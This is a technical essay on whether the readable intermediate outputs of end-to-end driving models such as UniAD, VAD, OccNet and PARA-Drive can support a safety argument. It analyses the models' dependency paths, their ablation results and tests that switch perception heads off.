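# Intermediate outputs of end-to-end driving models as safety evidence

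## Intermediate outputs and the claim that only black-box testing remains

An end-to-end driving model is a learned system that turns sensor data, such as camera images and laser range measurements, into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. Many of these models also produce intermediate outputs: boxes around other road users, a map of the lanes, a grid showing which parts of the road are occupied, forecasts of where people will move, or a written rationale for the next manoeuvre. Engineers can read these outputs and score them for accuracy. A developer could therefore use them in a safety argument, the structured set of claims, reasoning and evidence that shows a vehicle is acceptably safe in a stated use. However, a model can output an accurate description of the street and still compute its path from other information.

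### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

The conventional design is a modular stack. One component detects objects, another predicts their movement, a third plans a path and a fourth turns the path into steering and braking. Each component passes defined data to the next, such as a list of boxes with positions, sizes and speeds, so engineers can test each component alone. They can run the detector on labelled images and count the pedestrians it misses, or give the planner a hand-made list of boxes and check that the path stays clear of them. After a crash, the logged boxes help to show which component failed. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) names this traceability as the advantage of the modular design. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) still describes perception, planning and actuation as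 layers that the company develops independently, although it blends in some end-to-end learning.

The modular design has drawbacks. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that developers optimize the components for different goals, the detector for its detection score and the planner for safe and comfortable driving. Errors also compound from one stage to the next. Kapse (2026) notes in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically outputs only a box and a class label, which leaves out scene context that could improve the driving decision.

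End-to-end models address these complaints by learning the connections as well as the components. Chen and colleagues define them as fully differentiable programs that take raw sensor data and produce a plan or control actions. "Differentiable" means that a training algorithm can trace an error in the plan back through every part of the system and adjust each part to reduce it. The parts then mostly exchange latent features, which are vectors of numbers with no fixed human meaning. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe how the field is shifting towards such systems. The term "end-to-end" has also broadened. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that many current models contain object lists, occupancy grids and maps, and count as end-to-end because their training centres on the final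 driving behaviour.

### One street scene

Suppose a car is driving down a two-way street, and a pedestrian steps out from in front of a delivery van stopped at the right-hand kerb.

A large network called the encoder merges data from the car's cameras and laser scanner into a bird's-eye-view grid, a flat map of the surroundings centred on the car. The grid might have 200 by 200 cells, each half a metre wide and holding 256 numbers, which makes about ten million latent values for an area 100 metres square. Some of these values encode the pedestrian's position, but no engineer decided which ones.

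Several small networks, called heads, decode the grid. One head outputs boxes around objects and, if it works correctly, one of them marks a pedestrian 14 metres ahead who is moving left. Another outputs occupancy, the probability that each patch of road is or will be occupied. The planner outputs the car's own path, perhaps as six points over the next three seconds.

How closely the boxes match the car's behavior depends on what the planner takes as input. If it takes only the boxes, the car does not brake for a pedestrian the box head misses. If it takes the grid directly, the car can brake for a pedestrian the box head missed, or fail to brake for one it located accurately. Both can happen without a software fault, because the box head and the planner are separate networks that each read the grid.

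The training objective explains why they can part ways. In its simplest form it is

L = L_plan + λ·L_aux

L_plan measures how far the planned path is from a good one, usually the path a human driver took in a recording. L_aux adds up the errors on auxiliary tasks such as detection and occupancy. The constant λ sets how much those tasks count, and at λ = 0 the model trains on the plan alone.

Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with it. Write θ for the encoder's weights, φ for the head's and ψ for the planner's, and suppose that the planner does not take the head's output. The three sets of weights then receive these signals:

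- encoder: ∂L_plan/∂θ + λ·∂L_aux/∂θ
- head: λ·∂L_aux/∂φ
- planner: ∂L_plan/∂ψ

The two tasks share only the encoder, and no term in the loss penalises a path that contradicts the boxes. An accurate box therefore shows that the pedestrian's position was available in the grid, but not whether the planner used it. If the planner does take the head's output as input, the head also receives a gradient from the planning loss, ∂L_plan/∂φ, so training the planner also shapes the readable output.

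### Supervision, interface and use

Developers can train with L_aux and then delete the auxiliary heads before the software goes into a car. Guan and colleagues call this auxiliary supervision and distinguish it from an auxiliary interface, an output that remains visible when the vehicle drives. They count auxiliary tasks among the main reasons modern systems work at all, since detection and forecasting losses give the encoder a much denser training signal than the path alone. But a head that exists only in training produces no output to inspect on the road. An interface can support debugging and monitoring there, though it requires extra computing time and calibration.

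For a safety argument, outputs that are "visible when the vehicle drives" need to be divided further into those that the planner takes as input and those that go only to a screen or a log. The latter are an interface for people, and deleting them would not change any planned path.

In their classification of explanations for driving models, Atakishiyev and colleagues group auxiliary information, such as a semantic map of road users, with a model's own attention maps as "intrinsic" explanations. Whether such a map is intrinsic to the decision depends on how the model's components are connected, which the category does not specify. Guan and colleagues are more cautious, noting in their survey that correct intermediate features do not guarantee a safe final action.

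### The black-box claim and who holds it

Sceptics argue that only black-box testing remains, which means putting the whole model in traffic or simulation and watching how it drives. They reason that a component test needs a specification of what the component should output for a given input. Latent features have no specification, so no test can find them wrong. Retraining can also change what each number means, so a test devised for last month's features may not be valid for this month's. The readable outputs do have specifications, but they come from side branches, and a branch can pass its tests without showing that the planner works.

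Critics of end-to-end driving hold parts of this argument more often than the whole. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, are among the best known. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they call the approach "neither necessary nor sufficient" for self-driving. They want regulators to have a say in how a car trades speed against caution, and they doubt that anyone could impose that choice on a single network. They also want engineers to be able to fix a reproducible mistake at once without making other behaviour worse. Finally, they doubted that such a system would fail rarely enough, which driving records can test without anyone examining the model's internals. None of these objections is a claim that only black-box testing remains. Their target was Tesla, a competitor of Mobileye. In *Autonomous Decisions*,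 they describe Tesla's software as running "from photons to driving control decisions" with no intermediary steps.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, comes closer to claiming that only black-box testing remains. Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* quotes him calling end-to-end learning "dangerous for safety". He said of machine learning's internals, "You have no idea what you're looking at." He proposes a middle layer that people can "wiretap". Mauricio Muñoz of the research centre AI Sweden told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong in an end-to-end model becomes "just short of impossible", and that such a model has more room to learn shortcuts than a set of small modules.

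Koopman does not think that testing could fill the gap. He told a forum of the US Transportation Research Board, "Testing alone has never proven safety." The forum's summary, TRB (2023), also records his estimate that proof by road experience alone would take more than 100 million miles. James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* that Koopman repeated the point three years later. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise hold that testing on its own is insufficient for assurance.

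If fatal failures occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, a developer therefore needs about 3/r miles without one. For a rate of one death per 100 million miles, that is 300 million miles, and strictly, the vehicle should run the same software throughout. Koopman told Yoshida that if Waymo, the robotaxi company, moved to an end-to-end design, saying that its earlier safety data carried over would be "a really suspect claim". Smaller updates raise the same concern to a lesser degree. So if the black-box claim is right, developers of end-to-end models are left with a kind of evidence that safety engineers consider inadequate by itself.

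Raquel Urtasun, founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, told ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International that the "black box" AI-first approach is "not explainable and/or verifiable". Yet Waabi calls its own end-to-end trained system "fully interpretable" because, according to Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, the stack is modular and produces intermediate representations that people can interpret. So Urtasun's objection is to end-to-end models without such representations.

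Chen and colleagues reject the black-box label more broadly. They write that end-to-end "does not necessarily indicate one black box", since a model can have intermediate outputs just as a classical stack does. Two of them, Li Chen and Hongyang Li, also worked on UniAD, a model whose perception, forecasting and planning are trained together. Guan and colleagues restate the complaint as one they find harder to dismiss, that failures are difficult to localise when developers optimise the whole stack jointly. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed design, in which learned features pass between components while the model also outputs objects and road layout. Waymo says these structured outputs let it validate correctness and safety while the car drives.

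These replies show that end-to-end models can have readable outputs, which sceptics already accept. Their objection is that an output may come from a side branch, so that the path would have been the same even if the output had been different. Showing that the output exists does not rule this out.

Component tests can lose their validity even when a model has visible module boundaries. Mathias Pillin, chief technology officer of Bosch Mobility, argues for "a structured architecture in the middle", with separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning. But according to Yoshida's account, he also told the audience that the interfaces between the blocks adapt during joint training. An interface that changes in training may no longer match the definition that made component tests possible. GM's *Compound AI* similarly notes that a design the company rates as safer than pure end-to-end still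 has internal processes that are hard to interpret, which complicates validation.

### What would make an output component evidence

The sceptical argument fails for a particular output if the output is accurate, the plan depends on it, and little other information reaches the plan without passing through it. Let y be the readable output, z everything else the planner takes in, and p = f(y, z) the planned path.

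Accuracy means that y matches the truth in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. An average score can mislead because a benchmark may count each missed object as one error, even though missing the pedestrian in front of the van matters far more than missing a parked car 80 metres away.

Dependence means that a change in y, with z held fixed, changes p in the right direction. If we remove the pedestrian from the boxes, the car should stop braking for her, and it should brake again when we put her back. A model can fail this test even if its boxes are excellent. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can produce planners that rely on the car's own motion or the route signal and neglect the visual evidence. Such a planner may continue a slowdown that has already begun, whether or not anyone is in the road.

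The remaining condition concerns bypass paths, the routes by which sensor information reaches the plan without passing through y. With y held fixed, changes in z should change p only within the limits the safety argument allows. The plan can depend on y and still violate this condition. For example, a planner that takes both the boxes and the grid might brake for boxed pedestrians in almost every test but fail to brake for one on a street where the grid resembles an empty road from its training data, and tests of the boxes would not reveal this failure.

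In a strict modular stack, the planner's only information about a pedestrian comes from the boxes, so it cannot bypass them. Developers of an end-to-end model usually have to demonstrate that its planner doesn't bypass the boxes either. This requirement conflicts with the reason for building the model, because the bypass carries information that boxes leave out, such as a pedestrian's posture or her glance towards the car. Closing the bypass would strengthen the safety evidence, but the planner would lose some of that information.

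A check placed after the planner partly solves this problem. Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the paths its model generates. If such a check can reject any path that conflicts with a readable output, that output constrains the car even when the planner ignored it. The output's accuracy then matters more. If the path and the readable output come from the same encoder, one missed pedestrian can corrupt both the plan and the check.

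## Tracing UniAD's outputs to the planned path

A developer can find many bypass paths before running any experiments by drawing the model's dependency diagram. The diagram has a node for each thing the model computes and an arrow wherever one computation uses another's result. It is easiest to draw backwards, starting at the planned path, listing its inputs, then the inputs to each of those, and so on back to the cameras.

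Each arrow needs a label for what passes along it, which may be latent features, decoded values that a person can read, or both. It also needs a label for when the connection operates, because some connections exist only during training and others only when the vehicle drives. If a route still leads from the cameras to the path after a readable output is crossed out, that route bypasses the output, and the planner can receive information about the street that the output does not contain.

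UniAD makes a good example because its developers published the wiring in detail, and other researchers have since taken it apart and rewired it.

### The five modules in order

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., CVPR 2023) presented UniAD. UniAD's encoder turns images from the car's cameras into a bird's-eye-view grid, B, which all five of the modules that follow take as an input.

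The modules are transformers, which work with queries. A query is a vector, here of 256 numbers, assigned to one object, one map element or the car itself. The module updates the query q by attention:

q_new = q + Σ_j a_j·v_j

Each v_j is a vector computed from one grid cell or from another query. The weights a_j sum to one and are larger where the content matches what the query encodes. A query that "attends to" the grid receives a weighted average of the vectors computed from the grid's cells.

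The tracking module starts with 900 queries for possible objects and one for the car itself, the ego query. It also carries over queries for objects it detected in earlier frames. After the queries attend to B, a small head decodes each into a box, a class and a confidence score. On the road, the module discards new objects that score below 0.4, and drops a tracked object once its score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds. It passes on the remaining queries and their decoded positions.

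The mapping module has 300 queries for lanes, dividers and pedestrian crossings, and one for the drivable area. Its readable output is a set of masks that mark these features on the ground. The next module receives the 300 queries as they are before the final layers that draw the masks. No later module receives the drivable-area query.

The motion module takes the object queries, the map queries and B. It forecasts six possible trajectories for each road user over the next six seconds. It processes the ego query in the same way, so the car's own movement and other road users' movements can influence each other.

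The occupancy module takes the object queries, their positions, the motion module's queries and a coarser copy of B. It predicts which cells each tracked road user occupies now and will occupy at four later moments, up to two seconds ahead, and then merges these predictions into one map.

Finally, the planner combines the tracking and motion versions of the ego query with the route command (left, right or forward). The combined query attends to B in three layers, and a small network turns it into six waypoints covering three seconds. A correction step then moves the waypoints away from predicted occupancy.

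| Readable output | What passes onward | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes and tracks | Queries, plus decoded positions and headings | Motion and occupancy modules |
| Lanes, dividers, crossings | Queries from before the mask layers | Motion module |
| Drivable area | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Forecasts for other road users | Queries | Occupancy module |
| Occupancy | The merged map itself | Correction step |

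UniAD's planner gets information about objects, the map and the forecast motion of other road users only through the ego query, which collects it in the motion module. The planner does not receive the boxes, map or forecasts themselves. Occupancy is the only readable output that directly affects the planned path.

### The query and the box decoded from it

UniAD's tracking module passes mainly queries to the motion module, although the arrow between them on an architecture figure looks like a handover of detected objects. The box is a separate output, decoded from the same query for the training loss and for people to read. Hu and colleagues chose this interface, arguing that queries reduce the compounding of upstream errors better than boxes do.

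UniAD computes the box and the motion module's output from the same query with different functions, so either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a toy query for the pedestrian in front of the van might hold three numbers, (14, −1.2, 0.9). The first encodes her distance in metres and the second her sideways speed. The third has no label, but the motion module has learned to use it as a sign that she will keep walking. If the box head has a faulty scale and outputs 16 metres, the box is wrong, but the motion module still receives 14. If the head is repaired and the third number changes to 0.1, the motion module treats her as about to stop, even though the box is correct.

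A real query can change in far more ways without changing the head's output. If a head turns 256 numbers into 20, say ten for the box and ten class scores, then around any query there are at least 236 independent directions in which small changes leave the output the same, to first order. The downstream modules may respond to changes in any of these directions.

Errors can also enter after decoding. According to the software notes for OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, UniAD's plotting code drew planned paths flipped along one axis until a fix in August 2023. Anyone using those pictures to judge the planner could have blamed it for the plotting error.

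The separation in UniAD is incomplete because three decoded values affect later modules. The motion module uses each object's decoded position and heading to place its candidate trajectories, and the occupancy module also uses the position, so a misplaced box can cause a wrong forecast. Hu and colleagues do not describe the box's length and width affecting later modules in this way. The third value is the confidence score, which determines whether the tracker keeps the object's query. It may matter more for a safety argument than the box's geometry, since an object that scores 0.39 when it first appears is dropped from everything that depends on the tracker.

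### What happens to an object the tracker misses

If the tracker drops the pedestrian, the motion module has no query for her and makes no forecast. The occupancy module multiplies one feature vector per tracked object with a grid of scene features, which gives one layer per object. Without a query she has no layer, so the correction step doesn't push the planned path away from her. One low tracker score therefore removes her from both UniAD's boxes and its occupancy map, so the two are not independent detections, although they may look like it.

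The motion module and the planner both still attend to the bird's-eye-view features B, so the pedestrian's position can affect the planned path without passing through any object query. The planner's connection to B is the clearest bypass in the diagram.

In the paper's supplement, Hu and colleagues show a scene in which this route appears to matter. A fast car approaches an intersection from a distance, and the tracker misses it in one frame and finds it in the next. The tracker misses a stationary car in both frames. The planner's attention weights are still high at both cars. The developers count this as robustness, and their conference slides present it under the title "Recover from Upstream Errors".

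High attention weights around an undetected car may well reflect robustness, and being able to brake for a car the detector missed is an advantage. But the weights show only that the cells around the car contributed to the query, and that contribution may not have changed any waypoint. The example also weakens the boxes as evidence. If the planner can respond to cars that have no box, a good detection score does not establish what the planner is responding to, even for cars that have one.

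The bypass also does not provide an independent check on the tracker, because the tracker and the planner use the same grid. In one failure shown in the supplement, a large trailer with a white container fills the road, and the tracker gets the trailer's size and the headings of nearby vehicles wrong. Hu and colleagues describe UniAD's failures as mainly rare situations that affect all modules.

Hu and colleagues first train the tracking and mapping modules for six epochs, or passes through the data, then freeze the encoder and train all five modules together for another 20. The planning loss therefore never adjusts the encoder, and the planner has to work with a grid that earlier training shaped for detecting objects and drawing maps. This makes accurate boxes reasonable evidence that B contains the positions of road users.

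### The correction away from occupied cells

UniAD's correction step runs only when the car drives, not in training. It starts from the planner's path τ̂ and looks for a new path τ that minimises

f(τ) = λ_coord·‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ_obs·Σ_t D(τ_t)

D(τ_t) = Σ_c (1/(σ√(2π)))·exp(−‖τ_t − c‖²/(2σ²))

Here τ_t is the waypoint at time t, and c ranges over the centres of cells within distance d of the waypoint that the map marks as occupied at that time. The first term keeps the path close to the planner's proposal. The second is high near occupied cells and pushes the path away from them. Hu and colleagues set λ_coord = 1, λ_obs = 5, σ = 1 and d = 5.

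Suppose the car is about to pass the delivery van at the right-hand kerb, and the map contains one occupied cell, the edge of an open door, one metre to the right of a waypoint. Treat distances as metres and consider this waypoint alone. If it moves s metres to the left, the cost is

f(s) = s² + 1.995·exp(−(1 + s)²/2)

since 5/√(2π) is about 1.995. Leaving the waypoint in place costs 1.21, and moving it a full metre costs 1.27. The minimum is at s = 0.49, where the cost is 0.24 + 0.66 = 0.90. (The paper's notation also permits an unsquared first term, which would make the shift 0.46 metres.) For a car 1.8 metres wide and a cell half a metre wide, the original path would have overlapped the cell by 15 centimetres. The corrected one clears it by 34.

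The planned path actually depends on the cell, as a safety argument requires. If a tester adds or deletes the cell and keeps everything else fixed, anyone can use the formula to calculate the direction and size of the resulting change in the path.

The formula also shows the limits of the correction:

- If the map is missing an object, D is zero and the planner's path goes through unchanged.
- Influence grows with the number of cells. If the whole side of the van lies one metre away, as a row of half-metre cells, the waypoint moves 1.12 metres. Nothing in f refers to lane markings or the road edge, so the shift could take the car towards oncoming traffic.
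- The penalty is finite. When a single occupied cell lies exactly on the waypoint, staying put costs 1.99 and moving half a metre costs 2.01, so the waypoint stays. Most objects cover several cells and would dislodge it, but the example shows that the correction can't guarantee a clear path.
- The occupancy forecast ends at two seconds and the path at three. The last two waypoints have no forecast of their own.

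Hu and colleagues measured the effect by adding the correction to a planner that already attended to B and had been trained with a collision penalty. The share of planned paths that hit something fell from 1.39% to 1.05% at three seconds, and from 0.30% to 0.13% at one second. The paths also deviated more from the human driver's path, by 0.54 metres instead of 0.44 at one second. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues later found that the correction often produced zigzag paths near several objects, and that UniAD planned better without it under their revised scoring.

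### The module ablations

Hu and colleagues trained UniAD with different combinations of modules to find out which ones help. They used nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each. These versions trained for eight epochs instead of 20 and on shorter image sequences, so their scores differ from the final model's. The path error is the planned path's average distance from the human driver's path.

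| Modules trained | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planner only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| All tasks, as separate heads on shared features | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Tracking, mapping, motion, planner | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All five, connected as in UniAD | 1.004 | 0.430 |

The version with separate heads best supports a sceptic's case. It produced every readable output that UniAD does, yet it collided more often than a planner with no readable outputs. Its tracking score was almost the same as the fully connected model's (0.356 against 0.358) and its lane score was identical, but its forecasts and occupancy were worse. So two models can have almost equally good boxes and lanes while one collides about twice as often as the other.

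The earlier modules also improved each other's results. A motion module trained alone had an average forecast error of 0.815 metres, which fell to 0.736 with tracking and mapping and to 0.710 when the occupancy module was added.

The largest planning gain came with the occupancy module, which cut the collision rate from 0.717% to 0.430%. The nuScenes validation set has 150 drives with about 40 labelled frames each, which gives about 6,000 planned paths, so the difference is about 17 paths. The test is open-loop, so the plan never affects what happens next. Weng and colleagues also found that the test didn't count paths through pedestrians as collisions.

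Even a large and certain gain from adding a module would not show whether the planner depends on that module's output at run time. Adding a module simultaneously changes the training signal, the number of weights and the connections available at run time. The occupancy module also supplies the map that the correction step needs, so some of the improvement may come from the correction and some from better training of the rest of the model. Each version was also trained separately. A planner that never had forecasts may have learned to extract more from B, so its score does not show what the full model would do if its forecasts suddenly went wrong.

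The ablations support the weaker claim that forecasting and occupancy prediction involve information useful for planning, and that training can exploit it. To show that the trained model's path depends on a particular forecast, a tester would have to keep the weights fixed, change the forecast and compare the paths.

Forecast error and collision rate can move in opposite directions. OpenDriveLab's UniAD 2.0 release of October 2025 lists a larger forecast error than the original paper (0.79 metres against 0.71) but a slightly lower collision rate (0.29% against 0.31%).

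### How VAD and OccNet differ

Weng and colleagues diagrammed UniAD, VAD and OccNet side by side, separately marking latent features, compact readable outputs and connections used only at test time. In their diagram, the UniAD and VAD planners use latent queries, while OccNet's planner uses the final outputs of the perception heads.

*VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents the scene as vectors, so lane lines and forecasts are short sequences of points. In the paper's equations, an ego query attends to the object queries and then to the map queries, and a small network turns the result and the route command into a path. Decoded positions enter the attention step to indicate where things are, but everything else about the objects and the map passes in latent form. Guan and colleagues' survey summarizes the model as a chain from cameras to vectorized scene to trajectory, which could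 also describe a planner whose only input is readable vectors.

VAD's planner does not attend to the bird's-eye-view grid, so a pedestrian can affect the path only if some query represents her. But the equations include no confidence filter between the object queries and the planner, so a query could still influence the path even if its box scored too low to display.

Jiang and colleagues also say that the vectors act as "explicit instance-level planning constraints", which are three training losses. One penalises a path that comes within 1.5 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise of another road user's forecast position, so passing at 1.1 metres sideways adds 0.4 to the loss. The other two penalise paths that run near the road boundary or deviate from the lane's direction. Using all three in the ablation reduced the average collision rate from 0.28% to 0.22%, so the vectors did help shape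 the planner. The losses do not operate when the car is on the road, and a correct forecast of a collision would not by itself change the path.

For tests in the CARLA driving simulator, Jiang and colleagues added a branch that classifies traffic lights from a crop of the front camera image. The planner receives the branch's image features, while the readable label, red or green, is again a side output.

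OccNet comes closest to planning on an output that people can read. The model, described in *Scene as Occupancy* (Sima, Tong and colleagues, 2023), predicts a three-dimensional grid of half-metre cells and flattens it into a binary map. The planner samples many candidate paths with random speeds, accelerations and curvatures, scores each for safety, comfort and progress, and selects the best-scoring one that fits the route command. Up to this point, a pedestrian missing from the map cannot lower any candidate path's safety score.

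In a last step, which the comparison by Weng and colleagues does not mention in its text, a small recurrent network adjusts the selected path using features from the front camera. The adjustment may be slight, but it bypasses the map. A safety argument based on the map would therefore need either a limit on how far this network can move the path or another check of the path afterwards.

Sima and colleagues also compared plans made from predicted occupancy with plans made from true occupancy. The collision rate at three seconds was 1.35% with the predicted map and 1.30% with the true one. The difference may be so small because few of the recorded drives required an accurate map of pedestrians, or because the path depended on the map less than the design suggests. Either seems more likely than that the predictions were already good enough, since the best OccNet model had an overlap score of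 only 21% for pedestrians (the volume that the predicted and true cells share, divided by the volume they cover together). The collision figures alone do not distinguish these explanations.

### Questions to ask of an architecture diagram

Some newer designs are not a sequence in which each output feeds the next. *OccWAM* (2026) distinguishes models that predict occupancy before choosing an action, models that predict it for each candidate path to evaluate that path, and models that predict it in a parallel branch. Its own model generates future occupancy and the car's path jointly, so neither is simply an input to the other. The same questions apply to all of these designs, and the answers should come from the equations or the code, because figures often omit connections.

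1. What are all the inputs to the last computation that can change the path?
2. Does each arrow carry a decoded value, latent features or both? An arrow labelled "map" may carry map queries.
3. At which layer does the readable output branch off, and does the next module take its input from before or after that layer?
4. Does the connection operate in training, on the road or both? "Constraint" and "guidance" are often names for training losses.
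5. With the readable output crossed out, which routes still lead from the sensors to the path?
6. Which thresholds decide whether an object is passed on, and who chose them?
7. Which outputs disappear together when one upstream detection fails?
8. Can the output rule out a path, or does it only make the path more expensive?
9. Does the output cover the same seconds, the same area and the same kinds of road user as the path it is supposed to protect?
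10. Which parts of the model did the planning loss adjust, and has anyone tested the readable outputs since?

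## When perception outputs can be switched off

A tester can check whether a readable output affects a working model's planned path by switching off the head that produces it. The tester records the model's paths on a set of drives, disables the head, runs the same sensor data through the model with the same weights, and compares the waypoints. If the waypoints are identical in every frame, the output had no influence on the plan in those drives. If the code also has no route from the head to the planner, the result holds for every drive.

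If a planner samples paths from random noise, the runs with and without the output need the same random seed. If the model has a memory, the tester should replay whole drives, because an output may affect only later frames. If a separate check can reject or correct the path, the tester should compare the paths after that check. The tester should disable only the layers that decode the output. In UniAD, for example, removing the layers that draw the lane masks doesn't change the path, but removing the map queries changes what the motion module receives.

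A changed path is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. An empty list of boxes represents a clear road, and a block of zeros may be unlike anything in the planner's training data. Either can change the path without showing that the planner responds sensibly to a single pedestrian. The test is therefore better at showing that the plan doesn't depend on an output than at showing that the output constrains the plan.

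### PARA-Drive's removable heads

The architecture of PARA-Drive, which Weng and colleagues at NVIDIA built by rearranging UniAD, determines the result of the switch-off test in advance. The mapping, motion and occupancy heads run in parallel with the planner, and each attends to the same bird's-eye-view grid with its own queries. The planner takes the grid, the route command and, optionally, the car's speed and past path, but receives nothing from the other heads. In the notation used earlier, p = f(z), so changing a readable output y cannot change the planned path.

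PARA-Drive trains all its heads together, so the perception losses shape the encoder. After training, an operator can turn the perception heads off or run them less often than the planner. With all of them off, PARA-Drive runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD and spends most of the remaining time on its image network.

### What the perception tasks contribute in training

To find out which tasks the planner needs, Weng and colleagues trained versions of the model that each lacked one task. They tested each version open-loop on nuScenes, with the planner getting its information about the street only from the grid. They measured path error, collisions, how often the path left the road, and how often a waypoint fell in a different lane from the human driver's.

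| Tasks in training | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Off road (%) | Off lane (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| No mapping | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 3.03 |
| No occupancy | 0.82 | 0.64 | 4.19 | 4.43 |
| No motion forecasts | 0.86 | 0.60 | 4.05 | 4.49 |

Without the map task, the two usual scores, which measure closeness to the human driver's path and collisions, improved slightly, while lane errors rose two and a half times. A path can drift over a lane line and still do well on both scores, so a developer who looked only at them would have judged the map task useless.

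The map head therefore matters to PARA-Drive's driving, even though its output does not affect any individual path. The lane figures support training with a map task, but they do not support relying on the map at a particular junction.

Whether a task is necessary also depends on how the modules are connected. When the planner received the motion module's queries as well as the grid, dropping the occupancy task did not hurt planning, with collisions at 0.14% and lane errors at 0.82%. Weng and colleagues conclude that motion and occupancy prediction are partly redundant when one module feeds the next, but complement each other when they run in parallel.

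They began their study of placement by removing two of UniAD's connections: the occupancy correction and the map queries that feed the motion module. Collisions fell from 0.40% to 0.13% and path error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. They attribute this to noise in the map queries and to the correction not being used in training. Adding other connections did not consistently improve results. A collision rate of 0.13% is only about eight of roughly 6,000 paths, so small differences between versions mean little.

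The study of what modules should pass on matters most for a safety argument because it measures what is lost by closing the bypass. Weng and colleagues cut the planner off from the grid and gave it the output of a single module, either as latent queries or in readable form.

| Planner's only view of the scene | Collisions (%) | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None (route command only) | 5.88 | 4.66 |
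| Motion queries | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Boxes from the motion module | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Map queries | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Readable map | 1.22 | 1.59 |
| Occupancy queries | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Readable occupancy | 1.85 | 3.26 |

The planner that used boxes collided about seven times as often as the one that used queries from the same module. Neither collided at one second, but at three seconds the collision rates were 3.94% with boxes and 0.46% with queries.

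This comparison puts readable outputs at a disadvantage, since none of these planners received boxes, map and occupancy together, as the planner in a modular stack would. The queries may also encode information that is missing from their labels. Map labels describe lanes and road edges but not vehicles, yet the planner with only map queries rarely collided. Either those queries also encoded traffic, or few of the recorded drives required the planner to know about traffic.

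### The claim of interpretability and safety

Weng and colleagues say on their project page that PARA-Drive gains its speed "without compromising on interpretability or safety". They have three reasons for this claim. The heads can still be switched on to display the scene, inspect it or run a safety check. A faster planner can revise its path more often. The heads are also about as accurate as UniAD's when both models use the same image network, with tracking scores of 0.35 and 0.36.

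The perception heads run beside the planner, so an accurate box shows that the grid contains the object but doesn't show that the planner used it. A missing box is more informative because it suggests that the object's position may be absent from the grid, which is the planner's only source of information about the street. The heads can therefore help engineers find faults in the encoder, but not in the planner.

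The argument from safety checks is stronger, because an output constrains the car if a check can use it to reject paths. PARA-Drive has no such check, and its designers removed the occupancy correction that came closest to one. Adding a check would mean keeping the occupancy head on, which would lose some of the speed gained by switching it off. Running the head less often would reduce that loss, but at two updates a second its output could be half a second old, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in that time.

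In practice, a model's plan can be unsafe even when its perception is accurate. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) tested UniAD and VAD, whose planners are more closely tied to their perception modules than PARA-Drive's is. They rendered new camera images from 14 recorded drives, adding a vehicle that was stationary in the car's lane, approaching head-on or crossing from the side. A car that held its speed and steering would crash after about four seconds. They ran each scenario 100 times, with the car following the model's planned path. Both models failed severely "despite accurately perceiving the environment".

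They also tried a rule that ignores the planned path and brakes whenever the model's own detections put an object in a corridor ahead. According to *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025), the corridor extends two metres to either side and as far ahead as the car travels in two seconds. With a stationary vehicle in the lane, this rule did far better than the learned planners. The detections were good enough to prevent many of the crashes, but the planners did not act on them.

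The scenarios excluded pedestrians, and the images were synthetic. Ljungbergh and colleagues checked whether the images were realistic enough by examining how well the models' perception worked on them. Here the readable outputs were evidence about the simulator, which they can be even if the planner does not depend on them.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a single case in which UniAD detects a road user coming from the side but still plans to go straight. The paper's collision monitor detected the collision risk in that case. In another case, UniAD missed a bus directly ahead, and the monitor, which relies on UniAD's perception, missed the collision too.

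### SSR and LAW

If a planner can ignore its perception heads on the road, developers may ask whether it needs them in training. Li and Cui (2024), in *Navigation-Guided Sparse Scene Representation for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, removed them altogether. Their model, SSR, compresses the bird's-eye-view grid into 16 vectors, guided by the route command, and plans from those. It learns about the scene by predicting its own future features:

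L = ‖T_human − T‖₁ + ‖B̂_next − B_next‖₂

T is the planned path and T_human is the recorded one. B̂_next is the grid the model predicts for the next frame, given the 16 vectors and the planned path. B_next is the grid the model computes when that frame arrives. None of these quantities requires anyone to label pedestrians or lanes.

On nuScenes, SSR had an average path error of 0.75 metres and a collision rate of 0.15%, compared with UniAD's published figures of 1.03 metres and 0.31%. In closed-loop tests in CARLA, SSR scored 78.9 out of 100, and DriveAdapter, which was trained with map and object labels, scored 65.9.

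Li and Cui then added mapping and detection heads in PARA-Drive's parallel arrangement. Path error rose to 0.86 metres and the collision rate to 0.26%, the reverse of what Weng and colleagues found. Li and Cui acknowledge that the short training schedule may explain part of this, but starting from weights with long perception training raised the collision rate further, to 0.66%. SSR also has a substitute for the labels. Compressing the grid cut the collision rate from 0.43% to 0.20%, and predicting the future lowered it to 0.15%.

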